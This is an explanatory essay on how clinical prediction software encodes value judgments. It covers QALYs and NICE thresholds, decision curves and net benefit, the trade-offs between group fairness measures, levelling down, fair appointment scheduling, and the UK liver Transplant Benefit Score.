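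That difference could decide whether patients get the drug. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund. Its standard limit is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that NICE had not formally raised the limit since it was founded in 1999. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result of the change. For treatments of very rare diseases, it uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000, so it already values a QALY more highly for some patients than for others.

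NICE is also changing how it calculates QALYs. Its old value set came from a 1993 survey, and NICE argues that the public's priorities have probably changed since. The new set, described in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026), is based on 1,200 time trade-off interviews and gives more weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities. NICE confirmed on 27 August that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug industry's trade body.

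*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions, using the same clinical evidence, to see what difference the switch would make. In the 17 decisions about cancer, the estimated gain in QALYs rose by an average of 12.5%. In the 11 about non-cancer treatments that improve quality of life without extending life, the gain fell by 37.5% and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%.

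In the new set, most illnesses have higher utilities, and the utilities are closer together. Suppose the utility of a severe illness rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and that of a milder form from 0.8 to 0.85. A drug that gives someone an extra year with the severe illness now gains 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.5. A drug that turns a year of severe illness into a year of the milder form gains 0.2 instead of 0.3. Software trained to maximise QALYs with the old utilities would have to be retrained, because it would give too little weight to extra life and too much to relief of symptoms.

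### Disputes over QALYs

The most serious objection is that maximising QALYs discriminates against disabled people. Suppose a treatment would give two people ten more years of life each, and one of them has a permanent disability with a utility of 0.6. The disabled person would gain 6 QALYs and the other 10, so a system that maximised QALYs would treat the other person first. The utilities also come from the general public, most of whom have never lived with the disability they are rating.

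Defenders reply that if the disability had a utility of 1, curing it would gain no QALYs. One compromise is to count every added year of life equally and use utilities only to value improvements in quality. This removes the penalty in this example, but it counts ten extra years of severe pain the same as ten comfortable ones.

American lawmakers have mostly sided with the critics. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage or payment. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, barred it from using research in a way that treats extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people as worth less. A federal rule of 2024 then prohibited health programmes that receive federal money from denying or limiting care using a measure that discounts extra life because of disability. Researchers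 can still calculate QALYs, but a hospital that ranked patients by them would risk a discrimination claim.

QALYs can also favour the young. A cure might give 60 QALYs to a 20-year-old and 8 to an 80-year-old. Defenders say the method counts a year equally whoever lives it, and that the older person has already had the years the younger one would lose. An 80-year-old might reply that the years they have left matter just as much to them. The disagreement is about fairness, so better measurement of utilities won't resolve it.

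People also disagree about how bad each state is. Schneider and colleagues estimated a separate value set for every person in their survey. For moderate problems in all five areas, the average utility was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.38. About 61% of respondents thought the worst possible state was worse than being dead, while 39% preferred it to death. Grouping people by age, sex, income, religion, health and the other recorded characteristics would not help much, because together these explained only about 8% of the variation. The sample was younger and better educated than the British population.

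Suppose a patient must choose between one year in full health and two years with moderate problems in all five areas. By the average utility, the two years are worth 2 × 0.40 = 0.8 QALYs and the healthy year is worth 1, so software using the average would recommend the healthy year. If her own utility for the state is 0.7, the two years are worth 1.4 QALYs to her and the advice is wrong. She also loses her say in the decision, even when the average matches her view. The average is easier to defend for a shared budget, where a public body needs one number and can't satisfy everyone.

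Answers also depend on how researchers frame the question. Value sets come from asking people to imagine their own health, and the new UK EQ-5D-5L set tends to favour longer survival. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that when researchers instead ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents put better quality of life ahead of longer survival. Asking everyone the same questions lets NICE judge all treatments on the same basis, which is the usual defence of its approach, but a flaw in the questions can still favour some treatments over others.

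### The threshold probability

A doctor deciding whether to operate doesn't need a utility for every state of health. It is enough to know how the benefit of treating someone who has the disease (B) compares with the harm of treating someone who doesn't (H). If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

The *threshold probability* is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

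p = H / (B + H)

Suppose the woman with the ovarian tumour would gain 0.9 QALYs from advanced surgery if the tumour is malignant and lose 0.1 if it is benign. Her threshold is 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 10%, so a 15% risk of malignancy justifies the operation. If she expects a much harder recovery and puts the loss at 0.3, her threshold is 0.3 / 1.2 = 25%, so at the same 15% risk she should choose the more conservative surgery.

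The threshold also shows how many needless treatments a doctor would accept for each needed one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives 10% as a common recommendation for ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. At 10%, the odds of cancer are 1 to 9, so the doctor would accept nine needless operations for each cancer treated. When researchers consulted clinicians from different countries, the plausible thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, which is equivalent to accepting between 19 and 1.5 needless operations for each needed one.

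Some of this variation may reflect beliefs about how well treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the threshold for treatment is a 10% risk, because at that risk the drug prevents a heart attack in 1% of patients. The threshold would fall to 5% if the drug cut the risk by a fifth, or if the patient thought the side effect only half as bad as a heart attack. Two doctors with different thresholds should therefore check whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much each outcome matters.

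### Net benefit

*Decision curve analysis* uses the threshold to compare models. It counts the true positives (TP), who have the disease and get treated, and the false positives (FP), who get treated needlessly. For n patients,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a hospital tests two fixed rules for choosing whom to treat among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Rule A finds 80 of the cases and raises 120 false alarms. Rule B finds 65 cases and raises 35 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a case:

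- Rule A: 0.080 − 0.120 × 1/9 = 0.067
- Rule B: 0.065 − 0.035 × 1/9 = 0.061

At 25%, each false alarm counts as one-third of a case:

- Rule A: 0.080 − 0.120 × 1/3 = 0.040
- Rule B: 0.065 − 0.035 × 1/3 = 0.053

A net benefit of 0.067 is as good as finding 67 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The hospital should use A at the lower threshold and B at the higher one. The patients, the rules and the errors are the same at both thresholds, so the choice changes only because of the value placed on avoiding a false alarm.

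A *decision curve* plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and includes the options of treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0.

| Threshold | False alarms worth one case | Rule A | Rule B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.078 | 0.064 | **0.082** |
| 10% | 9 | **0.067** | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.040 | **0.053** | −0.200 |

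Rule A finds 15 more cases than rule B but raises 85 more false alarms, so the two are equal at a threshold of 15 / (15 + 85) = 15%, and A is better below it. If all the hospital's clinicians would choose a threshold between 5% and 12%, they can adopt A without agreeing on an exact figure.

They do need to agree on the range before they see the results. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) warns against choosing a threshold because the model does well there. In its example, a model for deciding on cancer biopsies looks useful at thresholds between 25% and 50%, but typical biopsy thresholds are around 10%, where using the model would be worse than giving everyone a biopsy. A company selling rule B could mislead buyers in the same way by showing only results for thresholds above 15%.

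### Measures that hide the weighting

Many studies of clinical AI report accuracy or the AUC (also called the AUROC), neither of which asks anyone to choose a threshold. For the two rules above, they give opposite answers:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of patients classified correctly) | 86% | **93%** |
| AUC | **0.83** | 0.81 |

Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. The AUC of a fixed rule equally weights the share of sick patients it flags and the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this implies a threshold equal to the disease's prevalence, here 10%. A developer who cites either measure as a reason to prefer one rule has in effect chosen a threshold, probably without noticing.

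The AUC of a model that gives each patient a separate risk depends only on how the model ranks them. Vickers and colleagues show the danger of relying on the AUC by dividing every prediction by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer now sees 4% and may turn down a biopsy. Net benefit would fall because the model would miss people whose true risk is above the threshold.

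Van Calster and colleagues still recommend reporting the AUC, since a model that can't separate sick patients from healthy ones is of little use. But they object to treating it as evidence that a model will improve decisions, and want researchers to report calibration and net benefit as well. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, add that the AUC doesn't show what individual patients gain or lose. Net benefit makes the exchange rate explicit, but it has the same limitation because it adds up results across patients and applies one rate to all of them.

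### Setting the threshold for one patient

Vickers and colleagues describe a patient with school-age children who wants to find any dangerous cancer while it is curable, and another who dislikes invasive procedures. The two may reasonably have different risk thresholds, so a hospital that gives every doctor the same alert at 10% will serve one of them poorly. To serve both, its software would have to display a well-calibrated estimate of each patient's risk. If the model reports 15% when the real risk is 30%, a patient with a threshold of 20% will wrongly appear to fall below it.

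Someone would also have to ask patients what they want. Software could guess from their age or sex, but the survey by Schneider and colleagues suggests that these guesses would often be wrong. They might also reproduce doctors' assumptions, for instance that older people don't want early diagnosis. Asking patients is feasible but takes effort. The survey took a median of eight minutes, and the researchers excluded 126 of their 1,000 recruits for skipping necessary questions.

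*Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (Dowie, 2026) adapts the survey for use during an appointment. The patient rates how bad each level of ill health is and how important it is to avoid the worst level in each of the five areas. A spreadsheet turns these ratings into a personal value set. The clinician then enters the health state that each treatment would probably lead to, and the spreadsheet shows its utility for this patient next to the national average. Dowie expects patients and clinicians to change their entries and see whether the preferred treatment changes. He also warns against taking the decimals too seriously.

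This is a prototype that still needs a clinical trial. To save time, Dowie replaced the hardest questions with rating scales, which many health economists distrust because people can give a rating without giving anything up. The spreadsheet also depends on the clinician's forecast for each treatment, so a doctor who is too optimistic about surgery could steer the result while appearing to follow the patient's values.

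Most patients may not need a long conversation about their preferences. If reasonable thresholds for ovarian surgery run from 5% to 40%, a woman with a 2% risk should have the conservative operation and a woman with a 70% risk the advanced one, whatever their exact preferences. Doctors could save the longer conversation for women whose risk falls between those limits, because their preferences could change the choice of operation.

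## Turning fairness into a measurable constraint

Net benefit adds up results over all patients, so a model can have a high net benefit while serving one group badly. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose patients for lung cancer scans, and the model misses far more cancers in Black patients than in White patients. A *group fairness measure* would reveal this by comparing a statistic, such as the share of cancers missed, across groups. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) found 62 such measures in 41 studies. Only 18 were designed for healthcare, and only one, net benefit within each subgroup, measured clinical usefulness.

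### Three kinds of equality

The best-known measures ask for equality in one of three things:

- *Equal selection rates*, or demographic parity. The model selects the same share of each group for a scan. This treats the groups as equally deserving of scans, whatever their recorded rates of cancer.
- *Equal error rates*, or equalised odds. The model misses the same share of future cancers in each group and raises false alarms for the same share of people who will stay healthy. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the missed cancers. The idea is that people with the same medical need have the same claim to care.
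- *Calibration within groups*. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% develop cancer, whichever group they belong to. The idea is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, so that doctors can apply one standard.

In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) examine when the first two are justified. Equal selection rates make most sense if selection benefits everyone and the groups differ only because of past injustice or biased records. A preventive treatment with severe side effects fails the first condition, because it harms people who would never have become ill. Weerts and colleagues also imagine a group with more disease because its members live where healthy food is hard to get. Equal treatment rates would require doctors to treat fewer of them, which would add to the original injustice.

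Requiring equal error rates avoids this problem because it accounts for who is actually ill. But error rates are calculated from the recorded outcome, so they can't reveal label bias, such as the bias from predicting cost instead of need.

### Why the measures conflict

A hospital can't usually satisfy all three measures at once. Let b be the *base rate*, the share of a group that has the disease. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of ill people the model misses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are ill. These quantities are linked:

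FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The derivation starts with the ill people the model finds, who make up b × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms. Multiplying these two quantities gives the false alarms as a share of the group, and dividing that by the healthy share, 1 − b, gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose a model has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 20% in each of two groups of 3,000 people, but the disease is three times as common in group A as in group B.

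| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| People with the disease | 900 | 300 |
| Cases found | 720 | 240 |
| False alarms | 480 | 160 |
| Share of the group flagged | 40% | 13% |
| False-positive rate | 23% | 6% |

A positive result is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model misses the same share of cases in each. Yet a healthy person in group A is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B. The hospital could lower group A's false-positive rate to 6% while keeping its PPV at 60%, but the model would then miss 79% of group A's cases. Alternatively, the hospital could raise group B's false-positive rate to 23% by flagging about 457 more healthy people, but this would reduce group B's PPV to 28%.

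Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates too. If a model that performs better than chance flags the same share of ill people and the same share of healthy people in both groups, it will flag a larger share of the group with more illness. These conflicts disappear if the base rates are equal. A perfect model could also have both equal error rates and calibration when base rates differ, but clinical models are rarely close to perfect, so developers have to choose between fairness criteria. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, argue that the choice should depend on the clinical use and the type of disparity, and focus on calibration in their work.

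### Adding fairness to training

Developers can act on a fairness measure before, during or after training. Before training, they can give some patients' records more weight, and afterwards they can use a different threshold for each group. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* found 267 papers that tried to reduce bias, 176 of which did so during training.

One method adds a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises

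average loss + λR

Here R measures how far the model is from equality. The developer chooses its weight, λ, and so decides how much accuracy to give up for equality. For equal selection rates, R can be the sum of the squared differences between each group's average predicted risk and the overall average. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One model has a loss of 0.40 and average predictions of 30% and 10%, so R = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Another has a loss of 0.41 and averages of 22% and 18%, so R = 0.0008. If λ is 0.1, the first model has the lower loss + λR, at 0.402 compared with 0.410. If λ is 1, the second has the lower total, at 0.411 compared with 0.420.

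The other method minimises the loss during training on condition that the gap between groups is no larger than a tolerance ε, for instance 2 percentage points. A common algorithm trains a model, gives more weight to the patients for whom the model's errors cause the gap, then retrains and repeats the process. The final system picks at random among the models from different rounds.

### The cost in clinical models

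In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested penalties on three databases: 198,644 hospital patients at Stanford, about 8.1 million patients from insurance claims and 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They defined groups by race and ethnicity, sex or age, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping. For each combination, they tried six penalties and ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10.

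Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model was well calibrated in each racial group, but its AUC was 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.66 for Black patients. Penalties on differences between groups among patients with the same outcome, which aim to equalise error rates, lowered performance for every group with few exceptions, and larger penalties lowered it further. The penalties also tended to make predicted risks less accurate. In one case, the strongest penalty widened the gap between men and women that it was meant to close.

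Penalties for unequal selection rates had more varied effects. Some changed performance very little, and one raised the readmission model's AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. That gain is encouraging because the model had performed worst for Black patients, but it is uncertain. They made up only 4% of the Stanford data, so the test set probably contained about 45 readmissions among them.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may reduce performance more than constraints would. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports a method that brought a fairness gap close to zero with about a 1% loss of accuracy, though the result comes from Adult, a standard non-medical dataset.

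Results were more mixed in a large clinical study. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used 366,825 records of outpatient opioid addiction treatment with drugs such as methadone. Its four models predicted who would stop treatment early, and all of them wrongly predicted this much more often for Black patients than for White patients. The table shows the gap in false-positive rates, in percentage points, before and after three corrections.

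| Model | No correction | Reweighted records | Constrained training | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not tested | 19.9 |

Most of the gaps nearly vanished, but often because false alarms became more common for White patients. In some cases they became more common for both groups. Reweighting the records to close the gap between younger and older patients instead widened it for two of the four models.

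The effect of these extra false alarms depends on how the clinic uses the predictions. If it offers flagged patients transport or counselling, a false alarm mainly wastes scarce resources. If it monitors them more closely, a false alarm also burdens the patient. The study measured only predictions, so it doesn't show how any correction would affect patients' treatment.

Published studies may also make corrections look better than they are. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, 86% of which reported success. Each study used its own standard for success, none tested its method in real clinical care, and none asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction in bias would matter.

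### Equal numbers without fair treatment

Anyone who uses a fairness measure as a constraint assumes that it will remain a good measure once software optimises for it. Weerts and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails, because the same gap between groups can have several causes. Unjust living conditions may have made one group sicker, doctors may have underdiagnosed it, or the model may have less useful information about it. The same mistake may also do more harm to people already in poor health. Each cause needs a different remedy, but any predictions that make the numbers equal satisfy the constraint, whatever caused the gap.

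Suppose a disease is equally common in two groups but often causes no symptoms in one of them, so the model finds fewer cases there. Requiring equal selection rates would make the model flag more people in that group. If it has no evidence about which of them are ill, many of the extra patients will receive a treatment they don't need, so the two groups won't benefit equally even though they are selected at the same rate.

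Separate thresholds are similarly limited because they can trade missed cases for false alarms but can't make a model better at telling who is ill. Suppose a test finds 90% of cases in group A with a false-positive rate of 10%, but only 70% of cases in group B with a false-positive rate of 20%. Software can equalise these rates by ignoring the test for a random 37.5% of group A and flagging about 37% of those people regardless of their results. Group A's results are then as bad as group B's, and nobody in group B is better off. Two patients in group A with identical test results could also receive different care by chance.

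### Levelling down

*Levelling down* means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains it with a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients. The figures below are invented to illustrate the paper's argument, with 100 future cancers in each group.

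| | Cancers found in White patients | Cancers found in Black patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Lower threshold for Black patients | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Higher threshold for White patients as well | 80 | 80 | 0 |

With the first change, the hospital finds ten more cancers but has to do some extra scans. With the second, it misses ten cancers it would otherwise have found, and Black patients gain nothing. A hospital that looked only at the gap would prefer the last row.

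Software often produces the result in the last row because developers usually ask for equality with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Changing the predictions the model is least sure about loses the least accuracy, since many of them are wrong anyway. Raising uncertain predictions in the worse-off group and lowering them in the better-off group therefore closes the gap with less loss of accuracy than raising the worse-off group all the way. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the toolkits closed the gaps in this way. They also cite a study of image-recognition software in which most fairness methods reduced the share of cases found in every group.

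Reporting only the performance gap between groups hides losses within them, and a combined score can hide them too. *EQPO* (2025), a method for training clinical reasoning models, uses scores that reward high average performance and small differences between groups. Such a score penalises a loss of performance but doesn't show which group it affects. Hospitals should ask for each group's results before and after any correction.

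### The case for keeping constraints

These problems are a reason to choose constraints more carefully. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who criticise equality constraints, instead propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require a model to reach an acceptable level of performance in every group. If the hospital required the lung cancer model to find at least 80% of cancers in each group, the second row of the table would pass and there would be no reason to miss cancers in White patients. Someone would still have to choose the 80% threshold, and a committed egalitarian might object to the remaining gap between groups.

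Treating groups differently can also correct a known error. During the COVID-19 pandemic, pulse oximeters overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which delayed their treatment. Suppose a device reads 2 points too high for these patients and a hospital gives oxygen to anyone below 92%. With a cut-off of 94% for them, patients with the same real oxygen level would receive the same care. Weerts and colleagues accept this kind of adjustment when its size matches the bias. It is harder to justify when nobody knows how large the bias is or whom it affects.

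Some losses to a better-off group are not levelling down, because they benefit someone else. If a programme has 100 places, giving one to a sicker Black patient means taking it from another patient. Missing a cancer in a White patient, by contrast, is levelling down because it does nothing for Black patients.

Some gaps may not need correcting. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* advises developers to consider how large a gap is, how many people it affects and how serious the consequences are. In a very large dataset, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Pfohl and colleagues would go further and judge fairness by the whole intervention's effect on patients' health, which might lead a hospital to decide against using a model.

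### The overbooked clinic

Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity by changing how the software uses its predictions, without changing the predictions themselves. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied clinics that give two patients the same appointment because they expect one not to come. Their data covered about 40,000 appointments at a large outpatient clinic on the US East Coast, according to Jercich's *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*.

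The software first predicts each patient's chance of turning up, then finds the schedule that minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime. That schedule puts the patients least likely to come into a shared slot or the slot just after it. If both patients in a shared 30-minute slot arrive, one waits half an hour and the next patient may also be delayed.

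Black patients at the clinic missed more appointments, which the researchers attribute to socioeconomic obstacles rooted in discrimination, such as trouble with transport. Black patients therefore got more of the bad slots and waited about 30% longer than other patients. Accurate predictions led to an unfair result, and a long wait could discourage patients from coming back.

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) compares four remedies. The last column shows how much worse each schedule performed than the standard one on the clinic's original measure.

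| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scheduling | About 30% | None |
| Assume everyone is equally likely to come | None | 14% |
| Remove socioeconomic facts from the model | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

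Removing facts such as postcode and employment from the predictions still left a racial gap in waiting times, because past missed appointments also correlate with race. The most successful method kept the accurate predictions but changed the objective function to minimise the waiting time of the worst-off group instead of that of all patients.

A small example shows why this can add so little to the average wait. Suppose 30% of patients are Black, and one schedule makes them wait 13 minutes on average while others wait 10, for an overall average of 10.9 minutes. A second schedule makes everyone wait 11 minutes. The standard objective selects the first schedule because its overall average is 0.1 minutes lower, while the new one selects the second because the worst-off group waits 11 minutes instead of 13. A rule that required only equal waits would also accept a schedule in which everyone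 waited 13 minutes. The new objective avoids this levelling down because making other patients wait longer improves the score only if it shortens the wait of the group that waits longest.

The researchers tested the method on simulated and real data, so the effect on patients in a working clinic might differ. Some people may object to software that takes race into account. Shanklin and colleagues reply that ignoring race leaves the existing disparity in place. They think US rules are less likely to prohibit using race in scheduling than in diagnosis, though the law varies by country and by use.

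Some patients will still get the overbooked slots, and under the race-based objective they may be people of any race who have trouble getting to the clinic. Minimising the longest individual waits protects those people more directly, but it leaves Black patients waiting 8% longer and makes the schedule less efficient. To choose between the two objectives, the clinic has to decide whether the worst-off are a racial group or the individuals who wait longest.

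## Combining several values in one score: donor organs

Unlike an unfair clinic schedule, an unfair decision about who gets a donor liver often can't be corrected later, because a patient who goes without may die before the next suitable organ arrives. Health systems therefore decide in advance how to rank the people waiting, and some write the ranking as a formula. The UK ranks most adults who need a liver by how much longer a transplant should help them live. The United States ranks people who need lungs by adding up points for several aims.

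Both scores use regression models whose coefficients stay fixed from one offer to the next. They are relevant to clinical AI because, even if a neural network replaced the regression, someone would still have to make the hardest choices, such as how many years of survival to count or how many points to deduct for a long flight. Both scores have also been used nationally for years, so there is a record of what happened to patients afterwards.

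### Estimating the benefit of a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) introduced the Transplant Benefit Score on 20 March 2018. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims, to gain more life-years from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The score is a patient's expected five-year survival with the liver on offer (M2) minus their expected five-year survival without it (M1).

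*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the scheme's designers chose this formula. They simulated ranking patients by need (M1), by how well the transplant should go (M2), and by the difference between the two, using patients whose records had not been used to build the models. They compared deaths on the waiting list and total life-years under each ranking, and judged the difference best. Neither deaths nor life-years reflect how patients feel while they wait, an omission that later became one of the main complaints.

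Expected survival here is the area under a survival curve, cut off at five years:

M = ∫₀⁵ S(t) dt

S(t) is the chance of being alive t years from now. Someone certain to live for five years has the maximum, 1,826 days. Someone with an even chance of dying immediately or living past five years has 913 days.

M1 is the harder of the two to estimate. The original model used 4,827 registrations from 2006 to 2012, and most patients in such data leave the list because they get a transplant. Doctors generally gave livers to the sickest patients, so those still waiting were healthier than those who had left. A simple analysis would therefore make waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to some of the patients who remained. If people with certain characteristics had a one-in-four chance of not having received a transplant by a given date, each one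 still waiting counted as four.

Few people are still waiting after two years, so there is little data on years three to five, and weighting cannot make up for that. When NHS Blood and Transplant revised the models, its working group agreed to use a simulated baseline curve based on other registries and on what seemed clinically plausible, so part of every M1 is an informed guess.

### Why older patients score higher

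In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) calculated scores for patients at Scotland's liver transplant unit. They had complete records for 1,808 people ill enough to join the waiting list, and used representative synthetic data for the other inputs.

| Median prediction | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
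| Survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Difference | 1,336 days | 712 days |

(The median scores were 1,317 and 706, because the difference between two medians is not quite the median difference.)

The older patients' predicted benefit was almost twice as large, although both groups had a median UKELD of 56. UKELD is the usual measure of how ill these patients are and is based mainly on blood tests. Patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the list. Some older patients could reach a benefit score high enough that they would probably be offered an organ with a UKELD below 49, whereas many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60 to reach that score.

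The five-year limit explains much of this. With a transplant, both groups are predicted to survive about 87% of the 1,826-day maximum, so M2 is nearly the same for both and nearly all of the gap comes from M1. A 30-year-old who might live another 35 years with a new liver gets no more credit than a 65-year-old who might live another 12.

An invented example shows what a 20-year limit could do. In it, 80% of transplant recipients in both groups are alive after five years. These survivors live on average for another 8 years if they are older and 13 if they are younger, out of a possible 15. The waiting-list term also has to change. In the example, no older patients and 20% of younger patients survive for five years without a transplant, and those survivors live for another 4 years on average. For younger patients, M2 is then 4.3 + (0.8 × 13) = 14.7 years and M1 is 2.4 + (0.2 × 4) = 3.2 years.

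| | With a transplant | Without | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over, 5-year limit | 4.4 years | 0.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 25 to 49, 5-year limit | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 60 and over, 20-year limit (illustrative) | 10.8 years | 0.7 years | 10.1 years |
| 25 to 49, 20-year limit (illustrative) | 14.7 years | 3.2 years | 11.5 years |

The younger group now narrowly comes first. If older survivors lived for another 10 years instead of 8, their benefit would be 11.7 years and the older group would still come first. Extending only M2 would exaggerate the change, because it would put the younger patients' benefit at 12.3 years and leave out those who would have lived past year five anyway.

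A longer limit also needs data that nobody has. The models already rely on a simulated curve after year two, and doctors have observed 20-year survival only in people who had their transplants at least 20 years ago. I don't think the table shows that younger patients should come first.

 The ranking depends on where the designers stop counting, and on guesses about years that few of these patients have yet reached.

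Older patients get priority because of the estimated coefficients and the five-year limit, not an explicit rule, so the priority was hard to see until someone ran the score on real patients. It may still be partly right, because offering older people livers first prevents deaths if they do die sooner than younger people with the same UKELD. Attia and colleagues note that death rates became equal across age groups after the scheme began. They also warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate.

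### Results since 2018

Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients survived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplant did not get worse, though a scheme that favours people close to death could easily have wasted livers on patients too ill to recover.

The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the scheme began, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly.

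A before-and-after comparison can't separate the formula's effect from the effects of other changes. Surgeons carried out 1,017 liver transplants from deceased donors in the year before the scheme and have averaged about 880 a year since, partly because of the pandemic. With fewer livers, more patients would probably have died under any ranking. The recent figures therefore don't show that the score has stopped working, but they make it hard to claim that the early improvement has lasted.

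The national score isn't used to allocate every liver. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to transplant centres, which choose the recipient themselves. About 10% of the other livers that reach the main adult list are randomly assigned to a separate pathway for people whose need UKELD doesn't capture, such as those with unbearable itching. The designers reserved this share because a formula based on survival would give these patients little priority.

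The scheme has needed regular repairs. In September 2019, an update to kidney and pancreas offering introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared in the ranking. NHSBT removed the change after eight days. It updated the score's estimates in October 2022, after concern that people with liver cancer were receiving few offers. In May 2023, it set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the new non-cancer models.

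### The review of the UK scheme

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but asked a formal review to reconsider the age weighting and the five-year limit, publish the calculation in a form patients could follow, and take quality of life into account. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after waiting for more than three years, had become too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. Under the current formula, surviving years like these lowers a patient's priority, because a day spent that ill adds as much to M1 as a healthy day.

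Weighting each day by its quality, as a QALY does, would change this. If a day on the list is worth 0.4 of a healthy day and a day after transplant 0.8, the younger group's benefit becomes (1,573 × 0.8) − (861 × 0.4) = 914 healthy days, and the older group's becomes 1,174. Older patients still come first, but their benefit is now 1.3 times the younger group's instead of 1.9 times. The five-year limit stays in place, so fixing one complaint would not fix the other.

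The reviewers' draft recommendations went further than adjusting the weights. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response of September 2025, they proposed:

- a score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a single system for all patients, with standard exception points for certain diagnoses
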